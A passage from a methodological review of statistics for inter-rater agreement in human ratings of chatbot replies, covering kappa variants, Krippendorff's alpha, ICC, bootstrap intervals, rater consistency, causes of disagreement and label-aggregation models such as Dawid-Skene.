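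Agreement that something is absent can also matter. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers working through a checklist of possible defects. If two engineers leave the same box empty, that is a real finding. They advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting it with the raw agreement, the share of each label and at least one alternative coefficient.

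*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests a system for extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports AC2, Gwet's coefficient for ordered scores, in its main text and kappa in an appendix. In the appendix, the paper acknowledges that kappa gives a substantially different picture but argues that AC2 is more faithful because most scores fell into one category. Even if that is right, the alternative coefficient should be easy to find, because a reader who skips the appendix will not know that the choice mattered.

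When raters choose between two models' replies, the way the analyst codes their votes can create or remove the prevalence problem. Suppose one model wins 90% of the votes and pairs of raters agree 90% of the time. If the analyst codes each vote by the winning model, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. If the analyst instead codes it by the winning reply's position, first or second, and the order was shuffled for each item, each label gets about half the votes and kappa is 0.80. The lower kappa measures whether raters agree on when the weaker model wins, while the higher one also includes their agreement that the other model is usually better.

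### Near misses on a scale

Plain kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. It is

1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × expected share),

where the sums run over all combinations of two scores, the expected shares come from each rater's own frequencies, and w is the penalty for the gap. With linear weights, the penalty is the gap itself. With quadratic weights, it is the square of the gap, so a 1 against a 2 costs 1 and a 1 against a 5 costs 16. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.91 for the dimension on which its raters disagreed most, because all the disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

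Dsouza and Kovatchev's students also scored each reply from 1 to 5. Their weighted kappa was 0.48 for these scores, and 0.43 for preferences that recorded how much better one reply was. When the researchers removed the items on which two students differed by three points or more, the figures rose to 0.70 and 0.72. Removing the largest disagreements from any dataset will raise a measure of agreement, so the rise is weak evidence for Dsouza and Kovatchev's interpretation that the remaining data are of high quality.

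### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these coefficients. It is

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole dataset. The analyst chooses the distance. For categories, it is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they differ. For scores, it is usually the squared difference. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if two ratings of the same item are as far apart as two ratings picked at random.

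When ratings are categories and none are missing, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss's kappa. For the two raters who agreed on 85 safe and 5 unsafe replies, alpha is 0.447 and Fleiss's kappa is 0.444. Alpha therefore has the same prevalence problem. But it works with any number of raters, any type of rating and missing data, which is why Stanford AIMS Lab calls it the default for messy datasets with many raters.

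It also works when raters can tick several labels for one item, but the result then depends heavily on the choice of distance. Menzner and Leidner describe three people who marked types of bias in news sentences from a list of 31. For one sentence, the first person chose two types and the others chose neither of them. Counted label by label, the three still agreed 89% of the time, because they all left most of the 31 boxes empty. Adding irrelevant labels to the list would raise the figure further. A distance based on the overlap between the ticked labels avoids this.

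Pooling different questions can inflate alpha as well. In *CLARA* (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), education researchers scored ten group discussions from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions, for comparison with a language model's scores. Alpha was 0.64 for all the scores together. For the separate dimensions, it ranged from −0.09 to 0.73, and six of the seven values were below the pooled figure. The average score was 47 on one dimension and about 77 on another, so two scores picked at random from the whole dataset tend to be further apart than two from the same dimension. This raises D_e and therefore alpha. The pooled figure partly reflects agreement that some dimensions score higher than others, so an analyst who wants to know whether raters agree about the discussions should calculate alpha separately for each dimension.

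### What severity does to a coefficient

Suppose a strict rater gives three replies a 1, a 2 and a 3, and a lenient rater gives the same replies a 3, a 4 and a 5. The raters rank the replies identically, and their scores have a correlation of 1. But they never give the same score, so percent agreement is 0. Alpha is also 0, because the squared difference between the two scores for each reply is 4, the same as the average squared difference between any two of the six scores.

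The intraclass correlation (ICC) deals with severity more explicitly. The previous section used V_items for the variance between items and V_raters for the variance of ratings around each item's mean. If the same raters score all the items, the analyst can split V_raters into V_severity, the variance between raters' average levels, and V_rest. There are then two ICCs for a single rating:

- Absolute agreement: V_items / (V_items + V_severity + V_rest)
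- Consistency: V_items / (V_items + V_rest)

In the example, V_items is 1, V_severity is 2 and V_rest is 0, so the ICC is 0.33 for absolute agreement and 1 for consistency. The ICC formulas for the mean of k raters divide both V_severity and V_rest by k.

The right version depends on how people will use the scores. If every rater scores every model and only the ranking matters, differences in rater severity cancel out, so the consistency version applies. If different people rate different items, or if a reply passes when it scores at least 3, severity affects the result, so the analyst needs the absolute version.

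A real dataset with a large severity effect comes from *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Four experts scored the creativity of product proposals from 148 teams, most of which had used a language model. The strictest expert's average score was 3.05 and the most lenient's was 5.36. The table shows the agreement on the teams' scores.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.03 |
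| ICC for one rater, absolute agreement | 0.18 |
| ICC for the mean of four raters, absolute agreement | 0.46 |
| Correlations between pairs of raters | 0.35 to 0.55 |

The correlations show that the experts ranked the teams in broadly similar ways, even though an alpha of 0.03 is close to what random scoring would produce. Alpha is this low because the experts differed in severity. Two scores for the same team always come from different experts, so they always include that difference. Two scores picked from the whole dataset come from the same expert about a quarter of the time, and those pairs don't include it. Severity therefore raises observed disagreement (D_o) more than expected disagreement (D_e).

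All four experts scored every submission, so differences in their severity do not affect comparisons between teams. Huang and colleagues call the agreement modest, citing an ICC of 0.44 for individual proposals. That is too pessimistic for ranking teams, because the average correlation between two experts was 0.47, which by the Spearman–Brown formula gives the mean of four experts' scores a reliability of about 0.78.

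Correlations don't show how severely each rater scores, so a study that reports only correlations could conceal that one expert's 5 is another's 3. Analysts should list each rater's mean alongside the coefficient, and can also use a statistical model to correct the scores for severity.

### A kappa that had to be withdrawn

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An automated judge scored 8,830 responses, and five people rated 73 of them to check the judge. In the first version of the audit, Keough reported a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71 for the three main human raters and took this as evidence that people understood sycophancy in the same way.

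Keough later withdrew the figure because no grouping of the raters in the released data produced it. It seems to have come from an early draft, which used 18 responses and three raters and left out a fourth who "agreed with no one". Leaving out the person who disagrees will raise any coefficient, so a study that does this should report the coefficient with and without that rater.

The revised audit contains several kappas, and they measure different things.

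| Kappa | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 0.81 and 0.84 | The automated judge's three votes on the same response, for older and newer models |
| 0.78 | The automated judge's verdict and the merged human verdict |
| 0.58 | Pairs of human raters on a yes-or-no verdict, for nine of the ten pairs |
| 0.52 | The same, for all ten pairs |
| 0.31 | All five human raters together, on the responses they all rated |
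| 0.21 | Pairs of human raters on the 1 to 5 sycophancy score |

The main replacement for 0.71 is 0.58, which measures whether two people reach the same verdict on a response. But the audit is mostly about how sycophantic responses are, and the raters' kappa on that was only 0.21. Part of the drop may come from the finer scale, since plain kappa gives no credit for near misses. Even so, 0.58 is not evidence that people agree on how sycophantic a response is.

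The 0.58 average also leaves out one pair of raters. One of them gave the same label to all 18 responses the two shared, and Keough treats their kappa as undefined. That is correct only if the other rater used a single label too. If the other rater used both labels, kappa is exactly 0 and should be included, which lowers the average to 0.52.

The 0.78 measures agreement between the judge and a merged label, not agreement between people. The judge's verdicts matched the merged label on 96% of the responses, but its sycophancy scores correlated at only 0.23 with the average human scores. The human ratings are weak evidence in any case, because Keough was one of the five raters and three others were members of Keough's family. The audit presents their ratings as a consistency check, not as independent evidence.

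### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Researchers often describe coefficients in words, usually using bands from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch. They called values of 0 or less "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch recommended the bands as a guideline but admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

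These labels depend on the mix of items and the choice of coefficient, as well as on the raters. The two raters who agreed on 90 of 100 replies had "substantial", "moderate" or "poor" agreement by kappa, depending on how many replies were unsafe. By AC1, their agreement was "substantial" in the first case and "almost perfect" in the other two. In an example from real data, *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* reports a kappa of 0.70 ("substantial") and an AC1 of 0.83 ("almost perfect") for the same dimension. The review calls the agreement "moderate". Landis and Koch devised their bands for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply them to AC1.

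Whether agreement is high enough depends on how the ratings will be used. The experts in the creativity study had only "slight" agreement by alpha, but their average scores ranked teams fairly well. A kappa of 0.80, however, might not be enough if a single rater decides whether a dangerous reply reaches the public. In the balanced example with that kappa, the second rater disagreed with one in ten of the first rater's "unsafe" labels. Raters' consistency with themselves also sets a practical limit on how much they can agree with each other. If people give the same answer on only 70% of hidden repeats, 65% agreement between different people is probably close to the best the task allows.

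### Confidence intervals

A coefficient calculated from 50 items and four raters would have been different with other items or other raters. Analysts usually estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw items at random from the dataset, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original, and recalculate the coefficient. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Xie and colleagues did this 10,000 times and got an interval from 0.45 to 0.76 around their alpha of 0.64. The data are compatible with anything from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement.

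The interval is even wider when few items fall in the rare category. In the Gemini audit, the merged human verdict was "sycophantic" for only 9 of the 73 responses, and the judge caught 6 of them. The resulting kappa of 0.78 has an interval from 0.42 to 1.00. Kappa would have been 0.69 if the judge had caught 5, and 0.86 if it had caught 7.

An interval made by resampling only the items shows how much the coefficient might change if the same people rated other items. Most researchers want to draw conclusions about a wider group of people, so the analyst should resample raters as well, by drawing raters with replacement in each repetition and keeping their ratings of the drawn items. The same rater will often appear twice in a draw. The analyst must leave out pairs of a rater and their own copy, because they agree perfectly and would inflate the coefficient.

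The creativity study shows how much the choice of raters can matter. Huang and colleagues' estimates of each expert's severity give a V_severity of 1.09 with all four experts and 0.38 without the strictest one. If the other variances stay the same, removing that expert raises the absolute ICC for a single rating of a proposal from about 0.15 to 0.22. An interval based only on resampling the nearly 400 proposals would be narrow and would miss this uncertainty. A bootstrap over raters is rough with so few of them, so it helps to report the coefficient with each rater left out in turn.

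When items come in groups, such as responses to the same prompt, a bootstrap for an agreement coefficient should draw whole groups, so each prompt is drawn with all its responses. The 8,830 responses in the Gemini audit came from only 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt, and responses to the same prompt tended to get similar scores. Keough calculates that the responses carry as much information as about 1,700 independent ones, which makes the audit's published intervals for sycophancy scores about 2.3 times too narrow.

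Software can also give the wrong confidence interval for Fleiss's kappa. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the variance formula built into several packages, including SPSS, is not valid for confidence intervals. Computing the interval with the bootstrap avoids this formula.

### Which coefficient to use

| Ratings | Coefficient | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
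| Categories, two raters | Cohen's kappa | Percent agreement and each rater's share of each label |
| Categories, three or more raters | Fleiss's kappa, or alpha if ratings are missing | Percent agreement by pairs |
| Categories, one of them rare | Kappa, with AC1 as a check | Share of rare labels that a second rater confirmed |
| Ordered scores, two raters | Weighted kappa | The weights |
| Scores, everyone rates everything | ICC: consistency for rankings, absolute agreement for cutoffs | Each rater's mean |
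| Scores, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences | Each rater's mean |
| Several labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha with an overlap distance | Agreement on each label |
| Preferences | Share of agreeing pairs, and alpha | The rule for ties and how votes were coded |

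## Finding out why raters disagree

A low coefficient doesn't show why raters differ. A kappa of 0.3 could come from vague instructions, from a few people clicking at random, or from careful raters who want different things from a chatbot. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort. Reading a sample of split items takes an afternoon, and asking raters for reasons adds a little time per item. Showing people the same items again, or reworded versions of them, requires extra ratings and often means bringing back the same raters. The analyst needs the results of all these checks to tell the causes apart.

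### Reading the split items

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read examples from two datasets before testing how reward models and automated judges handle split preferences. (This is a different team from the one that built Community Alignment.) MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four people compared each pair and either called it a tie or said one reply was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers turned these scores into preferences, counting a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

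Both datasets had been public only with each item's ratings merged, and the public version of HelpSteer2 also left out the items with the most disagreement. The researchers obtained the individual ratings and put those items back. Anyone who studies disagreement in a published dataset should check whether its creators merged the ratings or left out items that raters disagreed on.

Zhang and colleagues called an item diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of items in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so both measures suggest more disagreement in MultiPref. But a stricter definition, which requires significant preferences on both sides, reverses the order, with 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2, so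 the share of diverging items is hard to interpret without knowing the definition used.

The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 diverging items in each dataset. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 new items from each dataset by cause. One item can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes the server and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
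| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One reply rejects physical punishment of pets and the other describes "acceptable" kinds | 16% | 0% |
| Ability | One reply declines to work out a garbled sum and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
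| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | Invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The causes of disagreement depend on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, which probably explains why safety and refusals cause disagreement there but hardly any in HelpSteer2. The samples are also small, so any of these shares could easily be off by ten points.

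Reading the items cannot establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreement comes from individual tastes and not from mistakes by raters. They looked at how two replies differed and inferred what the raters had disagreed about. The "errors" on their list are the model's, and the list has no category for a rater's slip or for a rater with no opinion. If a rater clicks at random on a pair with one long reply and one short one, the item will probably end up under "length". One way to test the list would be to sort some items on which raters agreed. If the replies in those items differ in length just as often, length explains little of the disagreement.

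Sorting disagreements by cause is itself a rating task, and the three researchers did not always agree. When their full sets of causes had to match, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. That is respectable for ten overlapping categories, but the researchers had helped to write the list, and people who hadn't would probably agree less.

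### Asking raters for their reasons

Raters can often explain what they disagreed about. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four people to label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves the matter open. The raters could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons, shown without names, made sense for its label.

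People upheld 89% of their own reasons. The researchers counted a label as an error if no one who had chosen it for that item later upheld their own reason. By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels on the 500 items were errors. Mistakes explained only part of the disagreement. Removing the reasons that their own writers did not uphold raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but the items still had 1.5 labels each on average.

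Alpha rose to 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only the reasons that at least two of the other three raters accepted. This increase is weaker evidence because the filter removes disagreement by design. The filter can also keep or remove the wrong labels. In one item, the first sentence gives a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second puts the price at up to $5. One rater marked the second sentence false because the first mentions cents, not $5. That rater later rejected this reason, presumably after noticing that the first sentence gives only a minimum, but two of the others accepted it, so the filter kept the label.

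A weakness of the method is that raters saw each other's reasons before judging their own. Some may have changed their minds because a colleague persuaded them rather than because they noticed a slip.

The reasons need to come from the raters, because other people may infer different ones. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) compared raters' own reasons on a similar task with reasons that linguists had inferred, and found substantial differences. Raters had often judged different parts of what a sentence conveyed. In about 13% of cases, people chose the same label despite understanding the text differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that raters who gave the same type of reason were very likely to choose the same label. If this also holds for chatbot replies, most disagreements occur because people attend to different things. However, the same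 pattern would appear if some people chose a label first and then looked for a reason to fit it.

### Showing people the same item twice

A rater can give a sensible reason for a choice and make the opposite choice on the same item a week later. Plank's idea of human label variation assumes that people usually give their best judgment, but that judgment may still be unstable. Within-rater consistency, or how often a person gives the same answer when shown the same item again, measures this stability directly.

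Researchers rarely report how consistently the same rater labels the same item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched a library of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that did. They then asked 16 crowdworkers to label 50 items for each of four tasks, and to label them again two weeks later. They chose items that earlier raters had disagreed on, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary items.

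| Task | Two raters agree | A rater repeats the same answer | Share of disagreement that inconsistency alone would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this post offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is this text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

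The last column is the rate at which a rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, divided by the rate at which two raters disagree. For all four tasks together, this is 25.8% divided by 33.3%, or 77%.

People are no more consistent when they judge chatbot replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to what the chatbot remembered about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply 51 times (68%). Unfamiliarity with the subject and near-identical replies probably don't explain the changes, because the questions were the participants' own and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially.

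When people had first called a reply "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". The study therefore tested its models only on clear preferences. That may be sensible, but the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate of 68% would run from about 57% to 79%, and comparisons by the same ten people are not fully independent.

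#### Why consistency limits agreement

Suppose a rater who saw the same pair of replies many times would choose reply A 80% of the time. Two of this rater's answers match if both are A (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are B (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so the rater's consistency is 68%. Another person with the same leaning would also agree with this rater 68% of the time, while someone with the opposite leaning would agree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

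In a large group of such raters, agreement is therefore at most 68%, when everyone leans towards the same reply, and falls to 50% when half lean each way. More generally, average agreement between people cannot exceed their average consistency if each person's leaning stays the same and each answer is independent of the last.

Agreement of 68% does not by itself show that many people hold a minority view. If consistency is also 68%, everyone may share the same weak preference. If consistency is 95%, people hold lasting and different views.

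In the table, inconsistency alone would produce about three quarters of the disagreement between raters. Lasting differences between them explain the rest, and these matter most when raters judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task that researchers often treat as objective. That ranking of tasks is tentative because there were only 16 raters.

These calculations depend on the interval between the two ratings. It has to be long enough for people to forget their answers, but if it is several months, some will have changed their minds for good reasons. Earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed found that consistency fell as the interval grew, so researchers should report the interval with any consistency figure.

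#### What repeats can diagnose

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeated ratings would also reveal why raters disagreed on each item. If raters disagree with each other but give the same ratings the second time, they probably have different perspectives. If they also change their own ratings, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the ratings are careless. As a test, two experts labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels did not match the pattern of agreement.

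The idea may still be right, because the experts hardly agreed with each other, with agreement coefficients from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks. Each item's consistency also came from only 16 pairs of answers, so its standard error is about 11 points. Repeats are more informative about whole tasks or groups of similar items than about single items.

To judge individual raters, an analyst needs enough repeats from each. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of a person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They estimate that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough. With 20 repeats, a consistency of 70% has a standard error of 10 points, which is precise enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank careful raters. Repeating 5–8% of items also yields enough repeats only for people who rate a lot. HelpSteer2's raters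 averaged 75 items each, so 5% would give about four repeats per person.

### Rewording the item

A rater may answer the same item consistently when it is repeated word for word, but answer differently when it is reworded. To test for this, an analyst can write two versions of an item with the same meaning but different wording, and show both to the same people at different times. When raters choose between two replies, swapping the positions of the replies is an even simpler test.

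Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such pairs in the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests seemed equivalent, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request.

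Differences in wording may not explain the differences in ratings. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so there is no way to know how often ratings would have differed by 30 points without any change in wording. One researcher also decided which requests were equivalent, and the raters may not have agreed, since their average for the reactor request was 80 in one version and 65 in the other. A rewording test therefore needs to include identical repeats, and wording matters only to the extent that raters are less consistent on reworded items than on repeats.

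### Four kinds of response

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues use these tests to sort responses into four types.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Typical sign | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view, but the form required an answer | Large swings on an identical item | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stood out | Changes with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
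| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task or scale, or inattention | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Similar answers across repeats and wordings | Use it, and preserve differences between people |

They propose four consistency tests: repeating an item at a different time, in different words, in a different order, and alongside other items about the same value. These tests can't detect raters who interpret the question differently from each other but stick to their interpretations. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may pass every test, so the analyst has to ask them what they meant.

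Direct evidence for the four types is limited. In PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies, the researchers found 136 cases where one person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. Only 44 of these involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 were selected because their scores differed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves.

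Ghafouri and colleagues also relied on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange. They classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. But someone who scores a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next may have misread the scale the first time. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe what raters were thinking.

### The risk in dropping inconsistent raters

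In the paper's most striking result, removing highly inconsistent raters changes the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. The details in the appendix only partly support the implication that many safety labels depend on unreliable raters.

The researchers divided the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, and repeatedly drew panels of five from each. Compared with panels drawn from all the raters, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when they removed the less consistent half, and for 11 when they removed the more consistent half. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150.

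Some labels would change no matter which raters were removed. Li and colleagues chose to include many borderline cases in their dataset, aiming to have 64% of the requests come from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. If 55 of 100 people call a request harmful, a majority of a randomly chosen 50 of them will call it not harmful about one time in nine. The study needed a comparison with randomly chosen halves but does not report one.

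The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. No one in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the paper groups different requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measures how much each person's ratings vary within a theme. It then divides this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, and counts a low ratio as consistent.

Suppose five requests about privacy range from harmless to dangerous. One rater objects to the whole topic and scores them all 90. Another considers each request separately and scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If both raters' scores vary widely across the rest of the dataset, the first rater will look very consistent and the second will look inconsistent, even though the second has not contradicted themselves.

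This could explain why the consistent half rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Those 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half as much, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13 points as the effect of filtering. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, which the researchers take as evidence that unreliable answers push labels in a permissive direction. The correlation would fit at least as well if the filter were removing permissive people who have real views and judge case by case. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, but people's views about harm could still be linked to it, and the correlation suggests that they are.

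A fairer test would use items that each rater saw twice in identical form. The analyst would drop the raters who contradict themselves most, separately drop the same number at random, and compare how many labels change in each case. The analyst could also check the answers that the inconsistent raters gave both times. If those answers consistently differ from everyone else's, the filter is removing a point of view along with the noise.

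### What each cause calls for

Two people should use the results of these checks to independently sort the split items by cause. They can assign several causes to an item or mark it "cannot tell", and they should report how often they agree.

| What the checks find | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters give reasons that rest on different readings of the question | Unclear task | Fix the instructions and rate the affected items again |
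| A rater rejects their own earlier reason, or misses obvious failures | Slips or carelessness | Retrain the rater, and drop them if it continues |
| Many raters change their answers on identical repeats | Weak or absent opinions | Offer "unsure", ask something more specific, or report that there is no settled view |
| Answers change with wording or position more than on identical repeats | Sensitivity to presentation | Vary the wording and order, and average over the versions |
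| Raters repeat their answers and give good reasons for different choices | Different tastes or values | Keep the split as a finding |

For unclear tasks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving examples and replacing broad terms such as "high quality" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity. But instructions can also create agreement by telling people what to prefer. A rule to favour the shorter reply would remove many of the disagreements about length in MultiPref, but the ratings would then measure how well people followed the rule. Such a rule is fine if the developer wants to enforce a policy on length, but not if the aim is to learn what users like.

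Disagreeing with the majority is not a good reason to drop a rater. Better reasons are that the rater fails items with an obvious answer, such as a reply that only repeats the prompt, or gives contradictory ratings on many repeated items. Even then, the analyst should look at the rater's answers before dropping the rater, and report the results with and without those answers.

Items that still divide people after these checks are contested items, and a larger panel will only measure the split more precisely.

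## Estimating a consensus and testing whether there is only one

Majority vote gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. If raters share an answer and their disagreements are mostly mistakes, a statistical model can improve on majority vote by estimating each rater's accuracy and the shared answers together, without an answer key. Most of these models assume that every item has one answer. This assumption is harmless for factual questions, but it can hide the contested items that an analyst most needs to find.

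### An error table for each rater

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method assumes that each item has a hidden true label and that each rater has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. If the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", two numbers define the table: the share of unsafe replies that the rater calls unsafe and the share of safe replies that the rater calls safe.

An analyst who knew the true labels could count each rater's errors, and one who knew the error tables could work out the most likely labels. Since the analyst knows neither, the method alternates between them:

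1. Take the majority labels as provisional true labels.
2. Estimate each rater's error table, and how common each label is, from the provisional labels.
3. Use the error tables to calculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose 20% of replies are unsafe. Rater A calls 90% of unsafe replies and 5% of safe ones "unsafe". Raters B and C are less accurate, and each calls 60% of unsafe replies and 30% of safe ones "unsafe". A now labels a reply unsafe, while B and C label it safe. The two possibilities have these weights:

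- Unsafe: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288
- Safe: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196

The probability that the reply is unsafe is 0.0288/(0.0288 + 0.0196), or 60%, although the majority label is "safe". In the next round, the reply counts as 0.6 of an unsafe reply and 0.4 of a safe one.

In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) point out that the model fits the ratings just as well if every true label is swapped and every rater is assumed to be mostly wrong. Starting from the majority labels usually avoids this swapped solution. Han and colleagues rule it out by requiring each rater's two accuracy figures to add up to more than 100%. If they add up to exactly 100%, the rater's answers carry no information about the true labels. This happens when a rater calls 40% of unsafe replies and 40% of safe replies "unsafe", because a reply is equally likely to get that label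 whether or not it is safe.

### STABLEVAL

Dawid–Skene usually ends by giving each item its most probable label. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to score AI systems but keeps the probabilities. Suppose an incorrect reply earns 0, a partly correct one 0.5 and a correct one 1, and the probabilities for a reply are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The reply earns 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75, whereas its most probable label would have earned it 1. A system's score is the average over its replies.

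The researchers wanted rankings that would change little with different raters. They repeatedly drew a random subset of the raters, ranked the systems again, and measured how much each system's rank varied. The table shows the average standard deviation of the ranks, so lower figures mean more stable rankings.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: chatbot replies, 6 systems, 65 raters | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
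| MSLR: summaries of medical research, 6 systems, 2 raters | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| ConvAbuse and QAGS: 2 systems each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

STABLEVAL did best on MT-Bench and worst on MSLR, where two raters and 39 summaries are too few to estimate error tables well. With all raters included, the three methods ranked the MT-Bench systems in the same order.

The MT-Bench result is also hard to interpret. The original votes were preferences, and the researchers counted a win as "correct", a tie as "partly correct" and a loss as "incorrect". The same reply may therefore be "correct" against a weak system and "incorrect" against a strong one, even if all raters agree on both comparisons. Because the model has no term for the opponent, this variation is attributed to the raters.

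In simulations with known true scores, Dawid–Skene had the smallest error in all 24 settings. STABLEVAL helped most when 40% of the raters were adversarial, with an error of 0.0055 against 0.0084 for majority vote. But it had a larger error than majority vote in six settings, including the one with only three ratings per item, although the paper describes it as consistently better. Bonagiri and colleagues say their aim is stability rather than recovering the true labels. Stability is useful but not enough by itself, because a method can rank systems the same way every time and still rank them wrongly.

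### How agreement reveals knowledge

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask people about an unfamiliar culture. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a solution, now called cultural consensus theory. It assumes that people who know the answers will agree with each other, while people who guess will agree only by luck. Tennis players, for example, should agree more about the rules of tennis than people who have never played.

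Let D_i be the probability that rater i knows the answer to a question, which Romney and colleagues call the rater's competence. A rater who doesn't know picks one of the L possible answers at random. Raters i and j both know the answer with probability D_i × D_j, and then their answers match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and their answers match with probability 1/L. The expected share of matching answers is therefore

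M_ij = D_i·D_j + (1 − D_i·D_j)/L,

which rearranges to

D_i·D_j = (L·M_ij − 1)/(L − 1).

For yes-or-no questions, the right-hand side is 2M_ij − 1. This correction for guessing is the same as the Brennan–Prediger coefficient.

Suppose three raters answer a long list of yes-or-no questions.

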